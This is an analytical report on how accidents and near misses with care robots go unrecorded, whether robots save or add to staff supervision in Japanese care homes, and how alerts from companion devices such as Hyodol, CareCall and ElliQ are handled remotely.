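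The division between the two kinds of harm isn't perfect. People can also trip over a sensor mat, and one resident nearly fell while climbing around hers because she didn't want staff to know she was going to the toilet. Conversely, the handbook describes a carer who couldn't answer a call because his powered brace was strapped over the pocket with his phone in it.

Near misses with monitoring robots are the hardest to count because they can go unnoticed. A carer sees a transfer aid bump someone's foot, but if a sensor is off all night and the resident sleeps soundly, nobody may ever know. Staff find out only if one of them happens to check the switch or the resident gets up and is hurt.

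Companion robots hardly appear. Both of the handbook's examples involve the physical robot rather than anything it said. One resident carried a robot off and staff couldn't find it, and another dropped one near her own feet. The questionnaire's only category for bad advice or distressing remarks was "other", a gap that would matter as much with talking toys.

### How much goes unrecorded

Mitsubishi warned that facilities may be overlooking minor near misses. It cited Heinrich's law, a rule of thumb from industrial safety that for every serious accident there are 29 minor accidents and 300 near misses. Five near misses per accident looks suspiciously low by comparison.

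The estimated share of near misses that facilities recorded depends on which of Heinrich's categories the survey's accidents belong to. If the 72 accidents correspond to his serious and minor accidents together, his rule predicts ten near misses for each, or 720, and facilities recorded about half of them. If all 72 were serious, it predicts 21,600, and facilities recorded fewer than 2%. People could have seen a doctor for a broken hip or just as a precaution, so the survey doesn't show which estimate is closer.

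Heinrich's rule may not apply to care homes. A ninety-year-old who trips is more likely to break a bone than a factory worker who trips. A larger share of mishaps among frail people should therefore end in injury, and a ratio well below Heinrich's could be accurate. The five-to-one figure is also uncertain, because the accidents and near misses were reported by two overlapping groups of facilities, and some facilities in each group didn't give a number.

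A comparison within the survey is better evidence of under-recording. Of the 195 facilities with a committee on the safe use of robots and other technology, 47 (24%) reported a near miss. Of the other 444, 42 (9%) did. Committees presumably don't make robots more dangerous, so part of the gap is probably due to staff looking harder for near misses and recording more of them. If better recording explains the whole gap, about 65 of the facilities without a committee had near misses they didn't report.

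There are other explanations. Facilities with more robots have more reason to set up a committee and more chances for something to go wrong. Some may have set one up in response to trouble, although only 13 of the 195 gave frequent accidents or near misses as a reason. The comparison makes under-recording likely but doesn't show how much there is.

Workers also disagree about what counts as a near miss. In the interviews, one facility said staff sometimes knocked a transfer aid against the toilet door or a wheelchair, but it didn't count a slight bump as a near miss. Another said electrode plugs often came off a wearable robot, but it didn't consider this dangerous. Both judgements may be right, but a more cautious facility would have recorded the same events and looked less safe in the survey.

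Few facilities tell manufacturers about the events they record. Although 84% of the 639 facilities had no manual for accidents and near misses with robots or other technology, 73% had a clear procedure for reporting them internally, nearly always their ordinary accident procedure. Only 7.7% said they pass near misses on to the manufacturer. That figure is probably too low, because almost half left the whole question blank, and 116 facilities (18%) named the manufacturer in a later question about which outsiders they inform.

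Only 23 of the 69 makers replied, and 13 of the 23 had never heard from a facility about an accident or near miss with the product in question. Six passed on information about near misses to their customers. The home that discovered the five-minute delay put a warning in its own guidelines, but another home with the same sensor might have to discover the delay for itself.

Reports to local government don't reliably show whether a robot was involved in an accident. One facility that Mitsubishi interviewed said it deliberately named the robot in its accident reports because it wanted officials to know how such devices were being used. Others may leave the robot out. In March 2026, the city of Hofu published a summary of 66 care accident reports, 53 of them falls, sorted by factors such as the person's age, the cause and the injury. A fall that followed a missed alert could easily appear in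 such a table simply as a fall.

The national collections also have gaps. The Techno-Aids Association relies on facilities and local governments to send in reports, and in July 2026 it wrote to every prefecture asking for help finding more. Its tally fell from 326 reports in the first year to 130 in the second. Care equipment can hardly have become 60% safer in a year, so the tally must depend heavily on who reports. The association's rules also exclude, in principle, events that the product itself caused, except for unexplained accidents and those involving poor maintenance or wear. Even with these exceptions, the collection will still tend to make human error look like the main problem.

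In a separate list, *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, the association compiles accidents that the health ministry, the Consumer Affairs Agency and a product-safety institute have made public. The list has 75 accidents for the same two years, including 33 deaths and 38 serious injuries. Most involved equipment that isn't robotic, especially electric scooters and powered beds, and the list's named categories include no monitoring devices.

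| Record | What it counts | Number | Where the events happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi survey, 2020 | Care-robot accidents that led to a doctor's visit | 72 in one year | Care facilities |
| Techno-Aids tally, 2023–2025 | Accidents and near misses with all care equipment | 456 in two years | 85% in facilities, 8% in private homes |
| Official published accidents, 2023–2025 | Mostly deaths and serious injuries with all care equipment | 75 in two years | 11% in facilities, 71% in private homes |

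As the last column shows, facilities send in most of the voluntary reports, but most of the deaths and serious injuries on the official list happened in private homes or to people who live in them. An older person living alone has no staff to report a near miss, so minor events at home mostly go unrecorded, while the authorities hear about the ones that put someone in hospital or kill them.

### Why trials don't settle the question

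Trials should give a better measure of harm, because researchers know how many people took part and can ask each of them what went wrong. But the trials are small; the randomised trial of PARO had only 40 participants. If nobody is injured in a trial of that size, the true risk over the same period could still be as high as 7%. A robot that injures one user in 50 would quite often injure nobody in such a trial.

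Trials also remove some of the conditions in which accidents happen. Researchers choose suitable participants, check the equipment and usually have someone close by. The fracture reported in the Mitsubishi interviews happened because staff on an ordinary shift hadn't learned the buttons, and a trial with trained operators would probably not have exposed that risk.

Injuries from rehabilitation robots and exoskeletons, which support or move a patient's limbs, are easier to count because the machine touches the body, sessions have a beginning and an end, and a therapist is normally present. In the handbook's two examples involving wearable walking aids, a wire pressed into a leg and left the skin red, and an object in a pocket caused a graze. A researcher can find such injuries by checking the skin after each session, then divide the number of injuries by the number of sessions to get a rate.

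Missed alerts from a bed sensor are harder to detect than sore skin from an exoskeleton, because examining the user doesn't reveal them. A difference in adverse event totals between trials of the two kinds of device therefore mostly reflects how visible the failures are. An exoskeleton trial that lists ten cases of sore skin may have tested a safer product than a monitoring robot trial that lists no adverse events.

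### Recorders and investigations

People involved in an accident often can't say what caused it. The official list includes 22 accidents with electric scooters, 17 of them fatal, and Techno-Aids notes that the cause often remained unknown or under investigation because the rider was alone. Scooters aren't care robots, but investigators face the same problem when an older person falls at home with only a robot nearby.

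The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues have proposed that robots carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder, and that independent investigators examine serious robot accidents as rigorously as air accidents. For a monitoring robot, a useful recorder would store the sensor readings, every alert and when somebody acknowledged it, and every change to the settings or power supply, all timed by the same clock. Some camera-based monitors already store footage, and Mitsubishi lists being able to analyse an accident from it as an advantage. Some models record only silhouettes to protect residents' privacy.

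For the missed alerts described above, an investigator could see at once from such a log that the link to the nurse call had been off since Tuesday, or that a video picture was running a minute late. But the log would be equally empty whether someone had pushed the mat under a chair or the resident was asleep. For the man whose sensor showed an empty bed, the log would confirm that the signal arrived, but not why the worker thought it was wrong. The investigator would have to ask the worker, and ask the home why nobody had taught staff what the reading could mean.

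At present the home usually investigates incidents itself. At one facility covered by Mitsubishi's interviews, the worker on the scene files a report, a committee considers what to change, and the carers hold a case conference. This is quick and involves people who know the resident. But they may also have bought the robot, set it up or ignored its alert, and the manufacturer may have the only complete copy of the data. An outside investigator would have less of a stake in the findings and could compare similar incidents across many homes.

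Staff must also be willing to talk. Mitsubishi promised facilities that describing an event would not put them at a disadvantage, and an investigator would need to offer something similar. If managers used a recorder mainly to catch workers who were slow to answer alerts, those workers would have a good reason to switch it off.

### What would settle the true rate

A reliable accident rate requires a count of both accidents and exposure. The natural unit of exposure for monitoring robots is one night when a sensor was supposed to be monitoring one resident, and for transfer aids it is one lift. Most manufacturers of connected devices could probably supply these totals from their own records. Accident forms would need to record whether a robot was in use, and whether and when it sent an alert.

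A study would need to cover many facilities to measure the accident rate precisely. At the survey's rate of one accident a year for every eight facilities, a study of 100 facilities would record about 12 in a year, and a count of 12 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 6 to 21. A study of 1,000 facilities would record about 120, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20%, but not the rate for each type of robot.

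Researchers could estimate how many near misses staff fail to report by comparing staff reports with an independent list. Suppose staff in a group of homes report 40 near misses, and a separate review of device logs and video finds 50, including 20 that staff reported. Staff then reported 40% of the events the reviewers found. If they report other events at the same rate, there were about 100 near misses in all, 30 of which are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous events, but it would still be far better grounded than Heinrich's ratio.

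To find out whether monitoring robots prevent more harm than they cause, researchers could have a group of care homes install the sensors in random order over a year or two. They could then compare all falls, and the time each person spent on the floor, between homes that had the sensors and homes still waiting for them. Simply comparing residents with and without sensors would make the sensors look dangerous, because homes tend to give them to the residents most likely to fall. The randomized study would also count falls that happen because staff have cut back their rounds, which no one would think to report as robot accidents.

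Even a rough rate of harm can't be estimated for private homes. Mitsubishi received so few reports from them that it based the home examples in its handbook on what facilities and makers thought might happen. The public agencies that hand out companion and monitoring robots could start by telephoning a random sample of owners every month to ask about falls, missed alerts and bad advice. They would also need to ask a relative or care worker, since some owners won't remember.

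## Whether robots in care homes save or add to staff supervision

A care home robot reduces supervision only if it saves staff more time watching residents than they spend fetching it, setting it up, checking it and fixing it. The strongest evidence that robots don't do this comes from one home where a researcher watched staff try three of them. Surveys of hundreds of homes provide the strongest evidence that robots do, but the most common robots in those surveys were monitoring systems, and none of the three in the single home were of that kind.

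### Three robots in one care home

James Wright spent seven months of his fieldwork at Sakura, observing the home before, during and after six-week trials of the Hug lifting robot, the PARO seal and the humanoid Pepper. The home had 80 residents, with an average age of 89, and 37 care workers, about half of them temporary or part-time (Wright, 2019).

Hug looked the easiest to justify. Japanese care workers still mostly lift people by hand, and staff at Sakura did so about 400 times a day, according to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Marshall (2023) adds in another review that 86% of them had back pain. Hug is a heavy, boxy machine with a robotic arm. In the Tech Won't Save Us interview *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, Wright explained that a carer moves the resident over the arm, presses a button to raise it, wheels the machine to a chair or toilet and presses another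 button to lower it.

Staff first had to bring Hug to the room. Hundt notes that it was too large for some rooms and corridors, where it could hold up everyone else. In MIT Technology Review in 2023, Wright reported that staff stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it around cut into their time with residents and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. If fetching and positioning the machine took two minutes each time, 400 lifts a day would add more than 13 hours of work. Hug could make up that time only where it let one carer do a lift that otherwise needed two.

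Staff at Sakura also objected to Hug because they wanted to care with their own hands. One told Wright that the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage", a remark he repeats in Danely's *Relatives and Robots*. Even a quicker Hug might therefore have failed there, but at least one other home has used Hug daily for more than two years.

PARO was easy to carry and residents liked it, but staff had to supervise its use. Wright's magazine article describes one resident who kept trying to pull off PARO's fur and another who refused to eat or go to bed without it. The article also cites a nursing home that reorganised its routines because residents with PARO needed closer observation.

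The robot Pepper led the afternoon recreation session, with music and an exercise routine. A care worker started it up and wheeled it to the front of the room, but residents joined in only if she stood beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. The session therefore still needed a care worker, who also had to look after the robot. Pepper had few songs and routines, so people grew bored within weeks and staff used it less. About 500 Japanese care homes had a Pepper by 2018, and a manager at its maker, SoftBank, acknowledged that some workers found it difficult to set up and wanted it to obey voice commands and move around by itself (World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens*, 2018).

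*Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* in Asian Robotics Review quotes Wright's list of the work the robots created, which includes monitoring them constantly while they were in use. Sakura's manager decided that none of the three robots had saved enough time.

The home did later adopt robotic vacuum cleaners, which Wright attributes to staff not wanting to clean the floors. A more important difference for supervision is that a vacuum cleaner can work in an empty corridor with nobody watching, whereas Hug, PARO and Pepper each occupied a worker for much of the time they were in use.

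The study covered only one home and three borrowed robots, and its six weeks were barely long enough for staff to get used to the machines. But Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought their robots, and found "substantial evidence" that people largely stopped using them within a few months, even though the purchase gave those homes a strong reason to persist.

### PARO without a facilitator

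According to Marshall, the robots in the Sakura trials were worth little to residents unless staff took part at the same time. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested something close to this in Australia. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, they report a cluster trial of 415 people with dementia at 28 care homes in Queensland, in which they randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups. In the first group, residents had the robotic seal, PARO, for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks, with nobody leading the session. The second group had the same seal as a plush toy, with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had their usual care.

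In videos, residents with the working seal looked at it more and talked more than residents with the plush version did. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who had only their usual care, but the working seal did no better than the plush one on mood or agitation. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire didn't differ between the three groups. Social Europe's *Robots in social care* lists an Australian trial among three that found no difference between PARO and a soft toy. If this is that trial, the description is too sweeping, because the working seal held residents' attention better, and holding the attention of someone with dementia for a quarter of an hour has some value.

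The PARO robotic seal isn't worth much staff time. Someone still has to hand out, collect, charge and clean the seal, and a soft toy needs only some of that. In the earlier trial, in which PARO reduced loneliness, an activities organiser ran the sessions. The two trials together suggest that the organiser contributed much of the benefit, although they measured different things in different people.

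### What subsidies show about staffing

In the 2017 survey that Eggleston and colleagues analysed, care homes with robots employed an average of 48 care workers, against 40 in homes without them. This is weak evidence about whether robots save work, because the homes with robots were also larger, had slightly frailer residents and were more likely to have a human resources manager. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, since homes that can't find staff may buy robots for that reason, which would associate robots with short staffing.

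To get round this, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that makes some homes more likely to buy a robot but has no other effect on how many people they employ. They took the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 and divided it by the number of nursing homes there, which gave values from zero to slightly more than one. Homes don't set their prefecture's plan, so if homes have more staff in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots per home, and nothing else about those prefectures explains the difference, the robots must have caused it.

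Suppose one prefecture plans to subsidise 25 more robots per 100 homes than its neighbour. The study's estimates imply that about 11 more homes per 100 will have a robot, and that the average number of care workers across all homes will be about 3% higher. If the robots caused the whole increase, it must have come from those 11 homes, so their staffing must have risen by about 28% on average.

| Effect of having any robot | Ordinary adjusted comparison | Subsidy-based estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
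|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +28% | +13% to +42% |
| All nurses | +7% | +39% | +14% to +63% |
| All employees | +6% | +26% | +5% to +46% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% | −32% to +16% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% | +106% | +73% to +139% |
| Homes that find it hard to keep staff | −2 points | −26 points | −50 to −2 points |

All of the extra care workers and nurses were on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time, offer fewer benefits and are easier to end. The average home had about 12 such care workers, so the estimate implies roughly a dozen more. (The study reads its logarithmic estimates directly as percentages. Converted strictly, the non-regular figure would mean nearly three times as many workers.)

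A dozen extra care workers is a lot for a home that has bought some bed sensors. It is also unclear who would pay them, since the government fixes the homes' prices, most homes are nearly full, and the study found no significant effect on revenue. It is more likely that homes replaced full-time workers with part-timers. The survey recorded how many people worked at each home but not their hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for that. A home that lost nine workers on 40 hours a week and gained 12 on 30 hours would have three more employees but the same amount of labour.

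The robot subsidies may also have been part of broader support for care homes. Prefectures paid for them out of a fund for improving care in general, and some also subsidised recruitment. The economists adjusted for whether a prefecture subsidised recruitment, but not for how much it spent. They did check that prefectures with and without robot subsidies had similar labour markets. The results are decent evidence that early robots didn't lead homes to cut staff, but the size of the reported increase in staff is hard to believe.

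A later study by three of the same economists, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), followed homes between 2020 and 2022. Homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff. Their residents also had fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position, and staff restrained them less often. Staff prevent these ulcers by checking residents' skin and turning them regularly, so if robots had drawn much attention away from residents, ulcers should have become more common. But this study had no equivalent of the subsidy plans to isolate the effect of robots, so well-managed homes may simply have been more likely to buy robots, keep staff and prevent ulcers.

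### Do the two bodies of work conflict?

The staffing estimates and Wright's research mostly concern different machines. In the 2017 sample, monitoring robots were about twice as common as transfer aids. Only 3.3% of homes had a non-wearable transfer aid, such as Hug, and even fewer had a communication robot, such as Pepper. The staffing estimates combine every type, so they are largely about bed sensors and provide almost no evidence about Hug or Pepper. Wright didn't follow a trial of a monitoring robot at Sakura.

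Higher staff numbers would be consistent with Wright's argument that robots create hidden work, because a home may need more people to do that work. A part-timer who spends her mornings charging and checking robots would appear in a survey as a new job. Better retention is harder to reconcile with that argument, since robots that make the job worse should drive workers away. The simplest explanation is that monitoring robots make the job easier, while the robots at Sakura made it harder.

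Monitoring robots might differ because a bed sensor works while the carer is elsewhere and needs her attention only when it sends an alert, develops a fault or has its settings changed. Even so, it can take up more staff time than it saves. In a hypothetical home with 60 residents, looking into every room four times a night at two minutes a visit takes staff eight hours. If sensors let them skip half the visits, they save four hours, but 80 alerts at three minutes each would use up all of that time. That is only four alerts a night for every three residents. The break-even point is somewhat higher, because staff would have made some of those trips anyway to answer a call bell.

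Workers' reports are consistent with a modest benefit. In a government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden of the job, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Managers were more enthusiastic. Of more than 700 whom Eggleston and colleagues surveyed in January 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. The two surveys' questions weren't identical, but the workers' answers probably deserve more weight because they make the room visits.

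Transfer aids divide opinion more sharply. In the same survey of managers, 88% agreed that non-wearable ones reduce physical burden. Staff at Sakura might have accepted that Hug was easier on the back and still refused to use it. A home can therefore have a robot that reduces strain, and be counted as an adopter in surveys, while the robot goes unused.

### Fewer people on duty at night

Japan has gone further than asking whether sensors help staff. It lets some homes put fewer people on duty because they have sensors.

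Some homes are allowed to have 0.9 care workers or nurses for every three residents instead of the ordinary minimum of one, but this may change little in practice. The custodial homes in the 2017 survey averaged 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse. That average counts part-timers as whole people, but most homes were probably still well above the minimum. The night rules matter more than this ratio because they set how many people must be in the building.

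Homes with one more night worker than the minimum receive a higher fee. In April 2018 the health ministry cautiously began to relax this requirement, letting homes qualify with 0.9 of an extra worker if at least 15% of residents had monitoring devices. In a ministry survey that autumn, only 5.8% of the 583 homes of eligible types with monitoring devices had filed to use the relaxed requirement. It would have saved them about an hour and a half of one person's time per night, which may not have justified the paperwork.

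In April 2021 the ministry lowered the minimum itself for conventional nursing homes, meaning those not divided into small living units.

| Residents | Usual minimum at night | Minimum with monitoring at every bed |
|---|---|---|
| 26–60 | 2 workers | 1.6 workers |
| 61–80 | 3 workers | 2.4 workers |
| 81–100 | 4 workers | 3.2 workers |

To use the lower figures, a home must have a monitoring device at every bed, and every night worker must carry an intercom or similar equipment. The home must also check for faults, have staff nearby who can come in during an emergency, and keep visiting residents who need it. After a trial of at least three months, a committee that includes night staff must confirm that residents are safe and workers aren't overburdened.

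The ministry treats a night as 16 hours, so six-tenths of a worker means one worker for about nine and a half hours. A home with 60 residents could therefore meet the lower minimum by having two workers for that long. For the other six and a half hours, it could have one worker, with sensors in place of the second.

Monitoring sensors can take over a second night worker's watching, but they can't lift residents or answer an alert while her colleague is busy. Suppose alerts come at random, two an hour on average, and each takes about ten minutes to deal with. About one alert in 20 would have to wait with two workers on duty, compared with one in three with a single worker. The staffing rule reduces staff time by a fifth over the whole night, but it makes a delayed response about seven times as likely during the hours when someone works alone. The second worker is also the person most likely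 to discover that a sensor has missed something.

In trials during the 2017 financial year, the ministry supported and studied 30 facilities that were introducing monitoring devices. In autumn 2018, researchers returned to 28 of them and collected questionnaires from 191 workers and 55 residents. A wider postal survey in the same project drew replies from 1,845 facilities. Among the 737 whose only robots were monitoring devices, 40% recorded fewer near misses and accidents per month after introducing them, 9% recorded more, 23% recorded no change, and the rest didn't answer.

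These results are encouraging about sensors, but they don't support a staffing cut. Very few of the homes had claimed even the small 2018 concession, so nearly all must have been using sensors on top of their normal night staff. The drop in near misses therefore shows that two workers with sensors do better than two without, whereas the 2021 rule depends on how one worker with sensors compares with two workers. Staff may also have recorded fewer near misses because they had begun to visit rooms less often and so saw fewer.

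Few homes had measured how robots affected staff time. Only 21.3% of homes with robots had evaluated them, and about a quarter of the homes that evaluated monitoring devices had compared how staff spent their time before and after introducing them. Subsidies had prompted 64% of the homes with monitoring devices to introduce them.

The later rule on 0.9 workers per three residents is more demanding. Homes must try out the technology for at least three months and give the authorities data on safety, the quality of care and the burden on staff. They must keep to the normal staffing ratio during the trial. This protects residents, but homes therefore report on how well the equipment works with a full staff before finding out how well it works with fewer people.

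### What would settle the net effect

The cheapest way to improve the evidence would be to add a question about how many hours each employee worked to the annual survey behind the subsidy study, which already covers robots, contracts and pay in nursing homes. Economists could then tell whether a home with robots provides more care per resident or has only divided the same care among more people.

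Prefectures could also produce much better evidence than the subsidy plans did, at almost no cost. They fund a fixed number of robots each year and generally serve applicants in the order they apply. If they drew lots instead whenever there were too many applicants, the homes that got robots and those that didn't would differ only by chance, even in how much they wanted one. Researchers would need to follow both groups for at least a year, because early results mostly reflect how long staff take to learn the machine and Wright found that many homes stop using their robots within months.

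In a sample of those homes, observers should record how much of each shift staff spend on rounds, on alerts (including false ones), on charging, moving and repairing the robots, and with residents when no machine is involved. The total should include work that the robots shift to people outside the building, such as the manufacturer's technicians or, for companion robots in private homes, social workers who read the logs. Results for monitoring robots, transfer aids and companion robots should stay separate, since an average across all three would mostly describe bed sensors again.

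The night rule needs its own trial. Among homes that already have a sensor at every bed, the ministry could randomly assign some to keep two night workers and others to use the 1.6 minimum with an on-call worker nearby. The main outcome should be the time between a resident needing help and somebody arriving. For falls that the sensors miss, researchers would have to estimate that time from video or from when a worker last saw the resident, because the alert log will have no record of the fall.

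## Remote supervision of companion robots in older people's homes

An alert from a companion robot in a private home may go to a company's office, a welfare worker with two dozen other clients, or a relative's phone. In a care home, a lone night worker may be slow to reach a resident, but she is in the building. How much a remote alert helps depends on who sees it, how soon, and what that person can do about it. Hyodol in South Korea, ElliQ in New York and CareCall, a telephone agent from the South Korean company Naver, handle alerts differently.

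### Hyodol: a daily report and a slow alarm

If a Hyodol doll detects no movement nearby for 24 hours, it notifies the company's "control tower", Aju Daily reported in 2023. Family members also get a notice when the doll's sensors detect an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025).

The 24-hour limit keeps false alarms down, because nearly everyone who is at home and well moves around within a day. But it also makes the alarm slow. If a woman has a stroke at nine on Monday morning, the alarm will go off at nine on Tuesday at the earliest. It may not go off at all if the sensor picks up her cat, or her own attempts to get up. It will go off needlessly if she spends the weekend at her daughter's without anyone telling the company.

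An alarm like this is better at finding people who have died than at rescuing people who have fallen. That is still useful in South Korea where, according to the AFP report in The Star, more than 3,920 people died alone in 2024 and lay undiscovered for a long time.

The doll's daily questions about health can reveal a problem sooner. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an app passes the answers to relatives and welfare centres. A welfare worker who sees that a client has skipped meals for three days can telephone her.

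This works only while people keep using the doll. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed 60 days of records from 64 owners. Among 51 of them, stroking, hand-holding and other contact with the doll fell sharply within three weeks. The study didn't count answers to the daily health questions, but those may well decline too. A worker who sees no answer has to guess whether the owner is ill, bored or out, or whether the doll has stopped working. The study doesn't show how often dolls stop working, because it left out owners whose sensors had failed and recorded too little.

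*Social Workers' Perspectives on Socially Isolated Older Adults* (2024) reports interviews with ten social workers who were among the first to use Hyodol with clients. They thought the doll provided company and emotional support, especially for people who had little regular contact with family. They also described two ways clients treated the doll as a person, which the study calls "imagination" and "projection".

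These social workers had pioneered the programme, so they may have been more enthusiastic than colleagues who had no choice about it. They could also judge companionship better than safety, because a social worker can see on a visit that a client is more cheerful but won't learn that the doll missed an emergency unless somebody tells her.

The dolls also make work for the people who supervise them. *Bury me with my Hyodol*, a post on the blog Slap My Bot, quotes a report from the news site Rest of World in which about six care workers in the Guro district described the dolls as their eyes and ears. The workers said maintaining the dolls had increased their workload but was worth it. A nurse who recommended a doll to one of the owners in the AFP report worried that families might visit less if they thought a device was looking after their parents. Families would then have fewer chances to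 check whether the doll's reports were accurate.

### CareCall: who listens to the calls

CareCall, a language model with no robot body, telephones people who live alone and chats with them for two or three minutes once or twice a week. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, studied a 2022 pilot in Seoul with 301 users. The users were in their 40s to 60s, and 87% received a low-income benefit. Other cities used CareCall mainly with older people and supervised it in similar ways.

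After each call, software rates the user's meals, sleep, general health, exercise and trips outside as positive, negative or unknown. It also flags possible emergencies, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. Seoul hired 14 part-time workers to check these results and listen to the recordings. Jo and colleagues call these workers teleoperators, though they don't control a machine remotely. A worker who heard something worrying told her team and phoned the user. If that conversation also worried her, she sent a report to the officials responsible for the user's care.

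Because CareCall would talk about almost anything, users asked it for many kinds of help, including free lunch deliveries, someone to go with them to the doctor, and repairs to a fan or refrigerator. One user said he was ill, couldn't afford a doctor and wanted to talk to a person who could help, but CareCall could only suggest that he see a doctor.

Whether anyone met these requests depended on who monitored the calls. In some cities, welfare officers did so themselves and could enrol a user in a lunch programme. The part-time workers in Seoul could only sympathise and pass the request on. One said she felt terrible that she couldn't help people who were desperate for someone to go with them to the doctor.

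Many users most wanted CareCall to recognise an emergency and call for help. Several had diabetes or had survived strokes, and one had signed up for every check-up call available for fear of dying alone. The developers refused to offer this because they didn't trust the software to catch every emergency. Their caution was reasonable, but it left the people who most feared an emergency with a service that wasn't designed for one. Someone lying on the floor may also be unable to answer the phone, leaving the software no conversation to analyse.

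The workers did find the recordings useful. They learned which users had jobs and friends and which spent most of the day in bed, and concentrated on the second group. When two workers discovered from the calls that users had been in hospital, they telephoned to ask how the users were. The workers learned of these health crises only after somebody else had dealt with them.

Listening to calls afterwards also couldn't prevent CareCall from saying the wrong thing. It once appeared to answer "Congratulations!" when a user said he felt unwell. Because it had no memory of earlier calls, it kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk. Naver introduced a version with memory in September 2022.

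One of the workers doubted that she could have telephoned 26 people twice a week herself, but the pilot's staffing makes it doubtful that automating the calls saved labour. The five workers Jo and colleagues interviewed each worked 16 hours a week. If all 14 did, Seoul paid for 224 hours a week, or about 45 minutes for each user, to supervise at most six minutes of conversation. In those hours, the workers could have called every user twice a week for 22 minutes, though with no time left for follow-up. A permanent service could probably manage with fewer hours, since everyone in a pilot is still learning, but automated calls won't necessarily save labour.

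### ElliQ: updates with nobody on call

According to the guide that ElliQ's maker provides for New York case managers, the device can't detect falls and isn't meant for emergencies. If an owner mentions an emergency, ElliQ tells them to contact a doctor or call 911. It can phone a contact when asked, as it did for the widow who fell and called out, but she was conscious and close enough for it to hear her.

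With the owner's consent, ElliQ can tell a chosen contact about changes in pain or mood, or about unusual health measurements that the owner has reported. A case manager can be that contact if she installs an app and the owner agrees. According to the guide, however, case managers are not expected to check the updates consistently or respond at once. The company's support line is open from nine to five, Sunday to Friday, and mainly helps with the device itself. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) write in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that ElliQ can also produce a weekly report for the owner to share with a doctor.

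ElliQ can also stop working without any obvious sign. After a power cut, its screen stays on, but the device won't work fully until someone presses a button on the base. A daughter who receives no updates that week may assume her mother is fine.

New York reduces the danger by choosing users carefully. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reports that the screening rules out people with dementia, and that the maker recommends the device for people without major problems with speech, sight, hearing or thinking. Most users should therefore be able to phone for help themselves, so the New York results can't show how well light supervision would work for people who are unable to call.

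| Programme | What the system passes on | Who receives it | When that person could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyodol | No movement for 24 hours; daily answers about health | The company, relatives and welfare workers | At least a day after movement stops; sooner if a daily answer is worrying |
| CareCall in Seoul, 2022 | Recordings, health ratings and possible emergencies | Part-time workers, who report to city officials | After the next weekly or twice-weekly call, when a worker is on shift |
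| ElliQ in New York | Changes in pain, mood or reported measurements | A contact the owner has approved | When the contact next looks at the app |

None of these is an emergency service in the ordinary sense. They are better suited to detecting that someone has been sleeping badly for two weeks, which is useful to know and doesn't require overnight monitoring. Because the device talks all day, owners and relatives may wrongly assume that someone is monitoring it all day.

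### What false alarms do to a supervisor

A faster alarm would need someone to answer it, and most of the alarms would probably be false. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency monitors 1,000 homes. Each home has one true emergency every two years, and the detector catches 90% of them but also sends one false alarm per home per month.

The homes have 500 emergencies a year. The detector catches 450 of them but also sends 12,000 false alarms, so only 3.6% of its alerts are real.

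If each alert takes ten minutes on the telephone, staff spend 2,075 hours a year on calls, 2,000 of them on false alarms. If one false alarm in five goes unanswered because the person is in the bath or out shopping, and each visit takes an hour, staff spend another 2,400 hours on visits to homes where nothing is wrong. Visits to the 450 people with real emergencies take 450 hours. The total is about 4,900 hours a year, or almost five hours per home, and staff spend about 90% of that time on false alarms.

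The agency also has to pay staff for the time they spend waiting between calls. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs, although telephone calls would fill only a quarter of that time. This affects small programmes most, because one with 100 homes would still need five people to answer between three and four alerts a day.

False alarms also make people less attentive to alerts. If the alerts go to a daughter, she will receive about 24 false ones for every emergency her mother has. By the time a real one comes, she will have learned from two years of false alarms to assume that it is probably nothing. Her trust is calibrated in one sense, since any single alert is very unlikely to be real, but ignoring a real one could kill her mother. Professional staff get tired of false alarms too. If they come to ignore one alert in five, only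 360 of the 500 people get help through the system, although the detector still catches 90% of emergencies.

Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. If it caught every emergency and sent the same number of false alarms, 4% of alerts would be real instead of 3.6%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, even if the detector then misses more emergencies. Suppose a less sensitive setting catches only 80% of emergencies but sends one false alarm per home every four months. Staff would then get 3,400 alerts, 12% of them real. If they can answer all of them, 400 people would get help, 40 more than with the original setting, when staff sometimes ignored alerts.

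One false alarm a month is an assumption, and real systems may do better. In 2020, an early version of CareCall called people in quarantine in the city of Seongnam and asked whether they had a fever or breathing problems. In *CareCall*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) checked the records of 13,904 calls and found that the software had wrongly taken 257 answers as reports of symptoms and had missed one real report. At that rate, calling 1,000 homes twice a week would produce about 1,900 false alarms a year, far fewer than 12,000.

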